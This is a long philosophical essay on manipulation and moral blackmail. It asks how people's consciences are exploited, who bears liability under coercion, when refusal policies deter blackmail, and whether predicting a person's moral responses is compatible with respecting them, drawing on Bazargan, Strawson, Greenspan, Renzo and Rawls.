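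Perhaps trusting people deal with more strangers and so learn more about how liars behave, while suspicious people keep away and never find out whom they could have trusted. Or perhaps people who can spot liars are more trusting because it is safer for them. The experiment was small, and its participants were watching for lies by strangers. Othello isn't watching for lies, because he takes Iago's honesty for granted. Even though trusting people in general may do little harm, trusting a particular friend can stop someone from checking what he says.

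### What good people get in return

Even if loyal and generous people face more unfair requests, they may still do better overall. Stanley and colleagues cite research in which people regarded those with a reputation for loyalty as better friends, employees and leaders. In *Who Is Trustworthy?* (2018), Emma Levine and colleagues found that people who feel guilt easily were more likely to repay a stranger's trust in games played for money. People have a reason to keep dealing with someone who repays trust, and perhaps to defend that person when someone else treats them badly.

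People try to acquire a good reputation because it is valuable. London Business School describes three studies of more than 1,000 working professionals, who favoured helping colleagues below them when others would know about it. Bolino and Grant (2016), in *The Bright Side of Being Prosocial at Work, and the Dark Side*, distinguish prosocial motives, such as the wish to benefit others, from prosocial behaviour. An exploiter mostly sees the behaviour, so if he picks whoever looks most helpful, he will sometimes choose someone who helps only when others will know and who will refuse a private request.

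Beyond a certain point, doing more good may earn a person little extra credit. Chicago Booth's *It (Sort Of) Pays to Be Nice* reports an experiment in which people rated the generosity of an imaginary professor who could donate up to $80,000. They thought him about as generous for giving $10,000 as for giving all of it, unless the researchers had asked them to imagine him giving various amounts. If colleagues judge each other this way, someone who works one unpaid weekend a year may get nearly as much credit as someone who works twenty. This is the best reason to worry about over-conscientiousness in particular, because an over-conscientious person keeps making further sacrifices for little more credit.

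### Which traits expose people, and to whom

Simon's general claim that manipulators do best with conscientious people remains unproven. The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that people with power over others are more likely to exploit those they know to be loyal or generous. The experiments with managers support this fairly consistently, but the employees in them were imaginary. Honesty and fairness didn't increase exploitation in the one experiment that tested them, and there is too little evidence on trust to decide either way.

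People who dislike refusing are vulnerable to almost anyone who can ask them face to face. This is more certain than anything known about loyalty, because the field experiments measured what people did with their own money and where they walked. But it isn't clear how much of this dislike is moral. To find out, researchers could measure new employees' proneness to guilt and fear of disapproval, then count over several years how often their managers ask them to work unpaid and how often they agree.

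## Should a good person give in when their conscience is used against them?

People who find it hard to refuse can practise refusing, but sometimes refusing is wrong. In *Moral Coercion*, the philosopher Saba Bazargan imagines a villain who will kill fifty innocent hostages unless you kill one innocent enemy of hers. In a second case, a villain is about to kill an innocent enemy and grabs three children as shields, so you can stop her only by shooting through them. Standing up to either villain might take great courage, but it could leave more people dead than giving in would.

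Bazargan calls both cases *moral coercion*. The coercer makes someone choose between two harms to other people and deliberately leaves no way to prevent both. She expects a decent person to choose the lesser harm, which is the one she wants. The coercion is active if she makes a threat, as the hostage-taker does, and passive if she arranges things so that resisting her would make matters worse, as with the shields.

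The sister who cancelled the night carer used the passive kind, but her brother's case differs from these because he harms only himself by giving in. Bazargan calls such cases "partial" and sets them aside. Someone who gives in to a hostage-taker may harm another innocent person, so it is harder to say what they should do.

### How the coercer uses a conscience

Bazargan starts with ordinary blackmail. A blackmailer can get money out of an adulterer only because the adulterer wants to keep his affair secret. The adulterer would better serve his own goals if he didn't have them. Bazargan calls this "hacking" a person's aims. In moral coercion, the hacked aim is a moral one. The villain would have gained nothing by threatening the hostages if you hadn't cared about them, so your concern for innocent people helped put fifty of them in danger.

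Hacking someone's aims isn't always wrong. Bazargan imagines a racist who could easily save a woman from a flood but believes morality requires her whole race to die out. A bystander who can't reach her threatens to devote his life to charity for her race unless the racist saves her. The threat exploits the racist's warped conscience but doesn't wrong him, because he already had a duty to save her. For Bazargan, hacking becomes a wrong in itself when the hacker uses it to wrong the person in some other way.

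Bazargan thinks moral coercers usually also wrong their targets by taking unfair advantage of the targets' obedience to rules the coercers break, and by removing the targets' moral permission to refuse. A robber's victim may refuse and take the consequences, but nobody may let fifty strangers die to preserve his own independence. Moral coercion can therefore leave a good person less free to refuse than a robber would, even if the robber is more frightening.

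Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences won't kill for the hostage-taker, so threatening her is pointless. This protection isn't a reason to adopt the belief, though, because if the hostage-taker made the threat anyway, the hostages would die.

### Does giving in let evil succeed?

Many people feel that there is something especially bad about doing what a blackmailer wants, even when it is the lesser evil. *Moral Coercion* quotes a 1981 paper on moral blackmail by Terrence McConnell, who says that someone who complies surrenders his moral autonomy and is in a sense "a puppet in the blackmailer's hands".

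The comparison to a puppet seems unfair to someone who weighs the harms, looks for a way out, and gives in only because refusing would be much worse. She is still governing herself by her own values, although the blackmailer has left her little to choose from. Refusing automatically wouldn't make her any freer, since a blackmailer who knew that she always refused could demand the opposite of what he wanted.

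Bazargan offers a more precise explanation of the feeling. In a hypothetical case, a killer on a roof can't get a clear throw at his enemy in the alley below, so he throws a bomb towards thirty children. He guesses that a passer-by will grab it and throw it in the only direction that will save the children, which is towards his enemy. She does, and the enemy dies. She foresaw his death but didn't intend it, and many philosophers think a foreseen killing is easier to justify than an intended one. Bazargan argues that she should still count this death as heavily as an intended one, because the killer intended it and brought it about through her. He sees this as one way that giving in lets evil succeed.

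The extra weight wouldn't stop her from saving thirty children, but it could decide a closer case. It also doesn't apply when the coercer does the harm himself. If you hold your fire because of the three children, you only allow the villain to kill her enemy. Bazargan adds that people have some right to refuse to be a coercer's instrument, so they may refuse when the two harms are close, even if giving in would be slightly better overall.

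Other philosophers deny that the killer's intentions should affect the passer-by's decision. Suppose she could throw the bomb towards either of two men, the killer's enemy or a stranger. If the killer's intentions made the enemy's death worse, she ought to kill the stranger. But the stranger has just as good a claim to live, so it would be fairer to toss a coin. This objection seems right. The feeling that evil has succeeded may show how badly the killer has behaved without giving the passer-by a reason to act differently.

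*Responding to Moral Blackmail* (2016) is more reassuring. It argues that there are no true moral dilemmas, because our obligations change when circumstances change through no fault of our own. When a blackmailer forces someone to choose between two normally wrong acts, that person can still make a right choice. If so, the passer-by did nothing wrong overall, but this doesn't settle what she owes the dead man's family.

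### Who should pay for the harm?

Philosophers say someone is *liable* to a harm if they have forfeited, by their actions, their right not to suffer it. For example, a careless driver is liable to pay for the damage he causes. Bazargan argues that the passer-by can be liable even though she ought to throw the bomb. The man in the alley has done nothing to lose his right to life, so she infringes that right by throwing it. He may therefore be allowed to defend himself against her, and she may owe his family compensation.

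However, the killer on the roof should be held responsible before she is, because he could have avoided harming anyone, whereas she could only choose who would die. If the man in the alley can save himself by shooting either of them, he should shoot the killer. If he dies, his family should seek compensation from the killer if they can.

The passer-by is less responsible because she has so few options, not because somebody coerced her. Bazargan tests this by changing the story so that the bomb is left over from an old war and rolls off the roof by accident. The two cases could look exactly the same to her, and it would be strange if she were less responsible in one of them because of a man she never saw. The killer's involvement matters because it means someone else should be held liable for the harm.

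Some philosophers go further and say that nobody is liable for doing what they were morally required to do. This view seems better when it comes to compensation. If the killer has fled, it is harsh to bankrupt a woman for saving thirty children, but also to leave the dead man's family with nothing. The fairest solution may be for the public to pay.

When a manipulator deceives someone instead of limiting their options, we can ask what the deceived person would have been liable for if the lies had been true. Suppose a liar gives a guard overwhelming false evidence that a man is about to blow up a crowded station, and the guard shoots him. The guard would have acted rightly if the evidence had been true, so the liar should be liable for the death. But Othello would have had no right to kill Desdemona even if she had been unfaithful, so Iago's lies don't excuse him.

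### Does it matter that the harm depends on someone's choice?

Larry Alexander's *Another Look at Moral Blackmail* compares the blackmailer's target with someone who can prevent a natural disaster only by doing something that would normally be wrong. Alexander thinks the blackmail case is more problematic only because the target has to predict what a free person will do.

The target has to predict both what the hostage-taker will do if they refuse and what she will do if they comply, and these predictions can make a big difference. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will kill all fifty hostages if you refuse. Refusing then leads to thirty deaths on average. If she is certain to release the hostages when you comply, the only death is that of the person she makes you kill. But suppose she is lying, and there is also a 60% chance that she will kill the hostages after you comply. Complying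 then leads to thirty-one deaths on average, because you have killed someone without making the hostages any safer.

People are sometimes easier to predict than nature. A captor who has already shot two hostages on schedule may be more predictable than a river in flood. So if predictability were the only difference between human threats and natural ones, we should sometimes give in more readily to a blackmailer than to a flood.

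But Alexander's comparison also leaves out how our response to a person affects what that person and anyone watching will do later. Paying a kidnapper may encourage him and others to kidnap again, while building a dam doesn't make the river more likely to flood. This gives us a reason to refuse that we don't have in natural disasters, though the hostages we refuse to save may not be the people who benefit.

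### Should armies discount human shields?

*On the Morality of Killing Human Shields* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, defends a partial refusal of this kind. It argues that when an enemy uses human shields, an army may partly discount their presence in planning the attacks the shields were meant to deter. Suppose destroying a rocket launcher would save ten civilians but kill twelve shields. The army shouldn't fire if every life counts equally, but it may if each shield counts for three-quarters of a life, because the twelve then count as nine.

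The article rejects two other arguments for a discount. One is that only the people who use the shields are responsible for the shields' deaths. The other is that the first victims of a rights violation, here the shields, must bear the harm and may not pass it on to other innocent people. The article's own argument is *rule-utilitarian*, which means that it judges a rule by the consequences of adopting it. A rule that allows the discount discourages the use of shields and avoids giving a large tactical advantage to those who break international law.

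An earlier essay in Boston Review opposes giving the lives of human shields any less weight, because one person's wrongdoing can't reduce another person's right to life. The essay discusses Israel's claim during its 2014 operation in Gaza that Hamas was using civilians as shields, and leaves open whether the claim was true. It does agree with the later article that people who use shields don't bear all the responsibility, since two people can both be fully responsible for the same murder.

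The essay also denies that human shields are like hostages. If an army refuses to withdraw and the enemy then shoots its hostages, the enemy has made a further choice, whereas shields die from the army's own fire. And an army that believes its cause is just must think the enemy partly responsible for every civilian death in the war, so it has no consistent reason to discount only the deaths of shields.

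The essay's reply to the argument from deterrence is that killing shields to discourage the use of shields would use the same people a second time. A rule-utilitarian could answer that a pilot who follows the rule is trying to destroy the launcher, not to deter anyone. That is true of the pilot, but the rule exists partly to deter, so some shields would still die for the sake of people whom future armies might otherwise use as shields.

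The rule might not even deter the use of human shields. An army that surrounds its launchers with civilians may hope that their deaths will turn opinion against its enemy. If so, making the enemy readier to fire helps the army. The rule would also tempt attackers to describe any civilians near a target as shields. It can be justified by its consequences only if armies respond to it in practice as its defenders expect.

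### When does a policy of refusal work?

The argument for refusing is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a blackmail attempt costs the blackmailer 10, whether or not it succeeds, and gains him 100 if the target gives in. If the chance of giving in is *p*, his average profit is

100*p* − 10

This is positive only if *p* is more than 0.1. Blackmail therefore pays only when the chance of success exceeds 10%.

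Suppose there are 100 opportunities for blackmail each year, and blackmailers take them whenever they expect to profit. Each time a target gives in, one innocent person is hurt, but if the target refuses, the blackmailer carries out his threat and hurts five.

| Chance that the target gives in | Average profit per attempt | Attempts per year | Innocent people hurt per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
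| 100% | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 15% | 5 | 100 | 440 |
| 5% | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A policy of refusing blackmail prevents all the harm if people nearly always keep to it. If they keep to it only 85% of the time, it is far worse than always giving in, because blackmailers still find it worth trying and most attempts end in refusal, which leads to the worse of the two harms. Someone who intends to refuse but might not manage it could therefore do more harm than someone who always gives in.

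Even if a policy of refusing works, people may be hurt while blackmailers are learning about it. If blackmailers need to see ten refusals before they believe in the policy, fifty people will be hurt in the meantime. That is half as many as would be hurt in one year of giving in, so the policy soon saves people overall, but it doesn't help those fifty. The complaint about using shields twice applies to them too, although the person who refuses doesn't hurt them directly.

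The policy of refusing works only if blackmailers know about it and correctly believe you will follow it. They must also care about profit. A hostage-taker who mainly wants publicity, or who wants the hostages dead, may not mind if you refuse.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why binding oneself can be an advantage, since there is no point in pressing someone for a concession he visibly cannot grant. A government might freeze the bank accounts of kidnap victims' families, for example, so that they couldn't pay a ransom even if they were desperate to.

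Conscientious people find it especially hard to make such a commitment believable. Once the villain has taken the hostages, it is too late to deter her from taking them, and giving in would save forty-nine lives. A person known for compassion can announce that she will refuse, but the villain has good reason to doubt her. Institutions can commit more credibly because they can leave the decision to a law or to an official who has no power to make exceptions. They also face the same kind of threat often enough that a reputation for refusing matters.

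Anyone who refuses blackmail as a policy also has to distinguish it from ordinary bargaining. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* compares the target's options with a default, which is what would happen if the other person decided not to blackmail them. Blackmail makes both options worse than the default, while in ordinary trade the options are better than the default. The sister who cancelled the carer left her brother worse off than if she had done nothing. The default is harder to identify when a sister has done every night for two years and says she can't go on. If her brother treated that as blackmail and refused on principle, he would be taking advantage of her.

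### Giving in without rewarding the blackmailer

The brother can't use a policy of refusal against the sister who cancelled the carer, because his father would suffer. But blackmail can also stop being worthwhile if the blackmailer gains less when the target gives in, so reducing that gain is another possible defence.

Suppose the target always gives in but later recovers 95 of the blackmailer's 100. The blackmailer spent 10 to keep 5, a net loss of 5, and nobody has had to abandon an innocent person. So the brother can go to his father's house, look after him properly, and then ask his sister to pay his lost wages and do the next two weeks herself. He can also arrange for any future carer to need both siblings' signatures before leaving, so that she can't take away his other options again.

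This works only if he can make her pay. A kidnapper may disappear with the money, and a sister may refuse to pay. But when the blackmailer is a relative, an employer or a council, the victim often knows where to find them, so they may not get away with it even if the victim gives in the first time.

### When the duty isn't real

People need a different defence against false duties, which disappear once someone checks the facts. If the brother had called the surgery, he would have learned that the doctor never wanted somebody in the house every night.

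Checking can also deter liars. With the same made-up figures as before, lying is no longer worthwhile once checks catch more than nine lies in ten. And refusing a liar who has invented a need leaves no one without help, unlike refusing a hostage-taker.

Different mistakes call for different checks. A phone call can correct a factual mistake. Waiting helps when someone has talked all evening about one person's needs, because by the next morning the brother may have remembered that his children need someone to put them to bed. Asking other people is most useful when the mistake is about himself, as in tightlacing. His wife can tell him that he can't work all day and sit up all night, even if he would like to think he can.

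A check helps only if the answer could change the person's mind. Othello questions Emilia about his wife, and she swears that Desdemona is honest, but he decides that this is just what a bawd would say. By then he has a way to dismiss any evidence of Desdemona's innocence.

Suspicion does harm too, mostly to honest people. Suppose 100 people ask a church for £20 to buy food, and ten of them are lying. If the church starts asking for proof of hardship, it saves £160 by stopping eight of the ten liars, but it also turns away 18 of the 90 who are really hungry, because they don't have the right papers. Most churches would probably rather lose the £160 than turn those 18 people away.

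If someone asked a church for £20,000, it would be foolish not to check their story. It makes sense to check more carefully when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and less carefully when someone may suffer while they wait. Liars know this, so they often claim there is no time to check. A person who suspects a false emergency can sometimes give a little help at once and decide about the rest later, for example by paying for a stranger's room for the night and asking questions in the morning.

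In families, suspicion mainly harms trust. If the brother rang the surgery to check everything his sister told him, she would eventually find out, and if she had been honest she would be hurt. He could avoid this by adopting a rule that applies to everyone, such as never agreeing to anything large over the phone and always talking to his wife first. The rule would delay an honest sister by a day without giving her reason to take offence, while a dishonest one would have to keep her story straight for another day and convince his wife as well.

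## Can one predict how people will respond morally and still respect them?

An honest sister has a different worry, which is that talking to her brother will feel like operating a machine. She wants to tell him, truthfully, that their father lay on the bathroom floor for three hours. After forty years, she knows that he will say nothing for a while, ask whether their father was cold, and then offer to come on Tuesdays and Thursdays, all while feeling that he is thinking it over.

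She hasn't deceived him or pressured him with anything but the facts, so on most definitions she hasn't manipulated him. Yet she may have failed to respect him, because she saw his conscience as a mechanism and knew how to trigger it. If that is a failure of respect, then understanding someone is enough to cause it, even if the understanding is never misused, and people who know each other well would find it harder to respect each other than strangers do.

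### Reasoning with people and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes we can take to other people. We normally take the *participant* attitude, in which we care whether people mean us well or ill and respond with gratitude, resentment, hurt feelings or forgiveness. When we take the *objective* attitude, we see someone as a case to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", as we often do with people who are very young or severely disturbed. This attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love. But Strawson thought that if our attitude to someone were wholly objective, we could talk and even negotiate with him, but only pretend to reason with him.

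Rae Langton applied this contrast to Immanuel Kant in *Duty and Desolation* (1992). Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian woman who had studied Kant's philosophy, wrote to him in despair in 1791. The man she loved had turned cold after she told him something she had long hidden. Kant replied with a stern sermon on honesty that treated her as someone who could judge it for herself. She wrote again to say that she found it easy to do her duty but that her life seemed empty. Instead of answering, Kant sent her letters to a friend's daughter as a warning about where an overheated imagination can lead, now treating Herbert as a case rather than as someone to reason with.

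Kant's treatment of Herbert is a good example of disrespect, but he seems to have understood her rather badly, so it doesn't support the idea that disrespect comes from understanding people too well. In her second letter, she raised a serious question about his own moral theory, whether a life of duty is worth living, and a reader who understood it would have had plenty to say in reply.

Manipulators usually mix the two attitudes by appearing to reason with someone while managing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers" rather than justifications, so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. The sister's story about the bathroom floor works as a lever, but it also justifies asking for more help, and giving people reasons would be pointless if reasons never affected them. Mills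 would ask whether the sister cares about the justification or only about the effect.

### What manipulators do to a person's reasoning

Knowing why manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong, helps us decide whether a predictable appeal wrongs the brother. Harm is part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He has helped her, and many people would say he was right to do it, but most of them would still have preferred him to find another way.

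Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues more broadly from welfare that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. That is a good reason not to manipulate someone about his own savings or health, which he probably understands best. It is a weaker reason when the manipulator appeals to his conscience, because then somebody else's welfare is often at stake too. For example, the sister may know better than her brother what their father needs.

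Kantians think manipulation is wrong because of how it treats people, whatever the results. Thomas Hill takes from Kant's account of respect the idea that we should try to reason with people instead of influencing them by nonrational means. Critics usually reply that Kant's rational agent is too intellectual. If respect allowed only arguments, the sister could give her brother the dates of the falls but not describe one. A Kantian can avoid this by allowing appeals to feelings that help people notice reasons, as pity does here. On that view, the sister has reasoned with her brother even though she knew what he would feel.

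Massimo Renzo (2025) offers a Kantian account of manipulation that fits moral motives especially well. In his view, manipulators interfere with people's ability to respond to reasons without switching it off. They lead people to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason, and make people's own efforts to act well serve the manipulator's ends. This explains why manipulators can so easily use morally responsive people, as Iago used Othello.

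Renzo thinks this applies even to Irving, who is only trying to help Tonya get what she wants. Irving still imposes his own goal of seeing her succeed, when she ought to be free to decide whether and how to pursue hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a difficulty for such accounts, since there are many sorts of reasons, including moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones, and it isn't obvious which of them manipulators must interfere with.

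Moral blackmail creates another problem for Renzo's account, as it did for Noggle's. When the sister cancels the night carer, she uses her brother's responsiveness to reasons for her own ends, but he doesn't fall short in any way. If falling short is essential, Renzo's account doesn't cover what she did to him. If it isn't, it would seem wrong to make use of anyone's readiness to do right, even by asking a stranger for directions.

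Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Manipulators usually count on people to make their own choices. She also denied that autonomous people would refuse all manipulation, because courtship often involves it and may even need it, and few people would want to live without romance.

Her opponents can reply that governing oneself takes more than making choices. The brother who believes his sister's story about the doctor chooses to sleep at his father's, but he is trying to meet a need that doesn't exist. And someone who is happy for a lover to play hard to get hasn't agreed to guilt trips. These replies seem right about deceit. They give no reason to object when the sister tells the truth and correctly guesses how her brother will respond, because he then understands his situation better. If she had guessed wrong, he would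 have had the same information and the same freedom to refuse.

### Other rights, bad character and unfair terms

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) says that most philosophers try to explain why manipulation is wrong without mentioning any other wrong the manipulator commits. She rejects this approach. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. The sister who lies about the doctor infringes her brother's right to an honest answer, and when she cancels the carer she infringes his right to a say in their father's care. Bazargan took a similar view of "hacking" someone's aims.

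To defend her view, Gibert has to find a right that each wrongful case infringes, and we must have independent reason to believe in that right. Nagging might infringe a right to be left in peace at home. It is harder to name the right that the sister infringes when she calls her brother selfish in private, knowing that he isn't, unless it is a right not to be manipulated. Sunstein has proposed a legal right against manipulation, but Gibert's argument would be circular if she appealed to such a right. Still, on her view the honest sister wrongs no one, since nobody has a right to be unpredictable.

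Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no single feature that makes an act wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and concludes that some manipulation isn't wrong to any degree. That doesn't quite follow, because each case could be wrong for a different reason, just as all poisons are dangerous though they damage the body in different ways. Cohen would need to show that some manipulation has no such feature at all, and whether any does depends on how broadly we define "manipulation".

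Noggle argues that manipulation is bad because the mistakes it induces are bad. But people often feel violated when they find out that someone has manipulated them, and they don't feel that way about ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a bus timetable. Perhaps they feel violated because they learn that someone meant them to make the mistake.

In a 2003 paper, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a readiness to influence other people too much, in the wrong ways or for the wrong ends. Someone with the opposite vice lets a drunken guest drive home because he thinks it isn't his place to interfere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this account doesn't distinguish manipulators from bullies, or from a person who keeps giving sound arguments after being asked to stop. But if Baron is right that people can also influence others too little, saying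 nothing doesn't guarantee that the sister respects her brother.

In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), the philosopher Patricia Greenspan looks instead at the relationship between the people involved. She thinks manipulators set up unfair terms of social exchange by taking more than their fair share of power over someone else's choices. This often breaks the trust the relationship depends on.

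Two of Greenspan's examples show why the terms may matter more than the mechanism. In one, psychology students use approving looks to condition their professor, a behaviourist who studies how rewards shape behaviour, to move out of his favourite corner of the room. They literally treat him as a mechanism, but he would probably laugh if he found out, and she sees nothing objectionable in it. In the other, a department wants to deny a female colleague tenure without being seen to criticise her, so it asks a woman known for her high academic standards to chair the tenure committee. The chairwoman may know exactly what is going on, share the department's opinion of the candidate and be proud of her own standards, yet still resent being its puppet.

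Greenspan's account also allows for relationships in which people give each other more latitude. We let a teacher make a subject sound more exciting than it is, and we let friends distract us from our troubles. A subordinate who makes her boss think her idea was his may only be making up for unfair terms of work that she didn't choose.

But the account depends on knowing what a fair share of power is, and Greenspan deliberately leaves some of that open. People's expectations of each other can't settle it. If the brother and sister grew up with a mother who got her way by sighing, they may both regard guilt trips as normal, but that doesn't make guilt trips fair. Even so, Greenspan explains the wrong of moral blackmail better than Renzo does. When the sister cancelled the carer, she made alone a decision that belonged to both of them, and that was wrong even though her brother then reasoned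 perfectly.

### Why respect needs this kind of knowledge

None of these accounts makes it wrong merely to know how someone will respond, and people couldn't trust each other without such knowledge. A woman who gives her neighbour a spare key predicts that he won't rob her. Such a prediction is usually a compliment, and he wouldn't feel more respected if she said she had no idea what he would do.

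Such a prediction is a compliment because it rests on what the person cares about. The sister expects her brother to ask whether their father was cold because he loves him, just as she would expect a good accountant to notice a missing invoice. This is different from expecting someone to agree because he is tired. But predicting people's responses from their good reasons doesn't guarantee respect. The sister who cancelled the carer also relied on her brother's love and good sense when she predicted his response.

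Ignorance can be disrespectful too. A manager who schedules an observant Jewish employee to work on Yom Kippur, after ten years in the same office, has disrespected her by not bothering to learn what she cares about. Consoling someone is also almost impossible without this kind of knowledge. A widower may blame himself for not calling the doctor sooner, or for having been short with his wife that morning, and a friend who doesn't know which can offer him only general remarks. A teacher who knows that a boy is ashamed of his mistakes can correct him in private, where he may be able to listen.

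The same is true of argument. If the brother's real objection is that he would be leaving his children in the evenings, his sister won't answer it by proving that the drive is short. The clumsiest appeals often exert the most pressure. Suppose she can predict that he won't say no on the telephone and that the word "selfish" will make him agree to anything. She can use those predictions to leave the decision to him, by writing a letter instead, leaving the word out, and telling him to take a week.

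Greenspan observes that too much tact can be insulting, because it suggests that someone can't cope with plain speech. The brother might read the careful letter and wonder why she didn't just ask.

Strawson called the two attitudes profoundly opposed but not altogether exclusive. He noticed that we sometimes take an objective view of normal adults, out of curiosity, to help decide policy, or for relief from "the strains of involvement". Parents have to combine the two attitudes for years, because a small child can't yet reason properly but is learning to. So the sister can reflect in the car that her brother is always irritable before supper, wait until he has eaten, and then listen to what he says.

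Whether a sister listens to her brother matters more than whether she planned the conversation. He might surprise her by saying that their father told him last week he would rather have a paid carer than see his son exhausted. If she is reasoning with her brother, she has learned something and may end up agreeing with him about the carer, but if she is managing him, she will look for a way round what he said. She may not know which she is doing until he says something she didn't expect.

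This also helps explain why many people would dislike learning that a friend had worked out exactly what makes them feel guilty. Old friends usually learn such things about each other without trying to, and each could hurt the other. A manager who keeps notes on what makes each employee feel guilty has learned it on purpose, and the employees have no such notes on him. On Greenspan's account, they would have grounds to complain about that imbalance of power even before he used it.

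### Arguing from values one doesn't share

Suppose the brother is a devout Christian and the sister is an atheist. She could remind him of the commandment to honour his father and mother. Researchers disagree about how well such moral reframing works. Whether she may use a premise she thinks is false is a separate question.

John Rawls thought that she may, if she is open about it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he discussed *conjecture*, in which we argue from what we take to be other people's basic beliefs, religious or secular, to show them that they can accept a reasonable political view. He insisted that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". We have to say openly what we are trying to do and that we don't hold these beliefs ourselves. Rawls was writing about citizens, but the condition suits a family too. The sister could say, "I don't believe in the commandments,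 but you do, and I can't see how you square this one with Sundays only." Her brother can then explain how he does, or tell her that she has misunderstood his religion.

Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy are stricter. Noggle (2021) explains in *Manipulation in Politics* that, for Dowding, the listener must come to accept a claim for the same reasons the speaker does. Speakers must also aim to find the truth together with their listeners, or to reach a genuine agreement, and be willing to change their own minds. The atheist sister fails the shared-reasons condition even if she hides nothing, because the commandment isn't why she thinks her brother should come more often. This doesn't prove that she is manipulating him, because Noggle points out that Dowding's conditions are meant to be enough to rule out manipulation, so influence that fails one of them might still be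 innocent.

The condition about shared reasons seems too strict as a general rule for persuasion. If the sister could use only her own reasons, she would have to ignore the beliefs her brother lives by, and he might fairly complain that her argument wasn't addressed to him. Religious believers who disagree with each other would also find it hard to discuss anything except what they had in common.

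Dowding's conditions are more convincing when a speaker has something to hide. Noggle describes a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party, but who makes voters afraid of immigrants as criminals. The politician and the voters then fear immigration for different reasons. This politician would also fail Rawls's condition, since he would have to announce that crime wasn't what worried him. Dowding's and Rawls's conditions would be harder to apply to an advertisement with dozens of writers, some of whom believed it. Noggle raises this as a general difficulty for theories that depend on what the manipulator believes.

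How much a speaker needs to disclose probably depends on how much the listener relies on her sincerity. The brother can look up the commandment and judge for himself what it requires. If he already knows that his sister is an atheist, she hardly needs to mention it. But if a stranger tells him, with tears in her eyes, that her faith taught her to give up her evenings, he takes her experience as evidence, and that evidence is worthless if she has no faith.

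The sister must also think the argument is a good one for somebody who accepts the premise. If she believes the commandment, properly understood, requires no more of her brother than he already does, she is exploiting his weak understanding of theology, even if she has told him that she is an atheist.

### Would it survive being explained?

Rawls's condition suggests a more general test: whether an influence would still work if it were explained to the person it is meant to affect. Annette Baier proposed a similar test for trust. As Greenspan reports it, trust is appropriate if we would still trust the other person after learning which of our psychological traits they are relying on. A sister could tell her brother that she is relying on his love for their father, but not that she is relying on him never to ring the surgery.

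"Survive" can mean that the influence would still work, or that the person wouldn't object to it. These often come apart:

| Influence | Would it still work if explained? | Would the person object? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing the father's fall truthfully | Yes | Probably not |
| Exaggerating the doctor's advice | No | Yes |
| Cheering up a gloomy friend by steering the talk to good news | Often not | Rarely |
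| An open guilt trip | Often | Usually |
| Cancelling the night carer | Yes | Yes |
| The abbot telling Francis that celibacy is no burden to a good priest | Perhaps | Perhaps not |

Asking whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it gives the wrong answer about cheering up a gloomy friend. Greenspan notes that a melancholy person may want to dwell on his misfortunes, so telling him about the plan could spoil it. He will probably be grateful afterwards, which is why Baier allows the person to learn of the influence later.

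The same question does not rule out open guilt trips. Greenspan describes a colleague who wants your agreement on serious administrative matters and always raises them just before you teach, in great agitation. After a while you see what he is doing and refuse to decide on the spot. But some of his agitation still reaches you, and Greenspan thinks you have a complaint about that even though the trick has failed. Cancelling the carer is even harder to rule out this way. The sister explained her whole plan from the airport, and it worked because her brother believed her.

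It is better to ask whether the person would object, but people can object to too much or too little. Janice, who embezzled money from her employer, might be furious with her father for reproaching her, though he would have done nothing wrong. Francis, who admires his abbot, might thank him for advice that is making Francis miserable. So we have to ask whether someone could *reasonably* object, which requires knowing what people owe each other. The test therefore depends on an account of fair terms or of rights and can't replace one.

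It is still useful as a check on oneself. The sister who is about to say that their father "didn't want to bother you" can imagine adding, "I'm telling you this because I know you can't bear to hear it." If she would be ashamed to add that, she should ask herself why. This wouldn't help someone who feels no shame, but such a person is unlikely to try it.

Explaining an influence can matter even when everybody already understands it. In another of Greenspan's examples, a boss presents every unpleasant job as a favour, on the grounds that he could have assigned something worse. In a variant that one of her students reported, employees also had to speak as if they had volunteered. They knew they hadn't, but they had no chance to say so or to discuss whether the arrangement was fair.

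The brother needed the same chance. If his sister had told him her plan a week earlier, he could have offered to take half the nights, or asked her to put off the holiday until they found someone else. By the time she rang from the airport, he knew everything, but nothing he said could bring the carer back.
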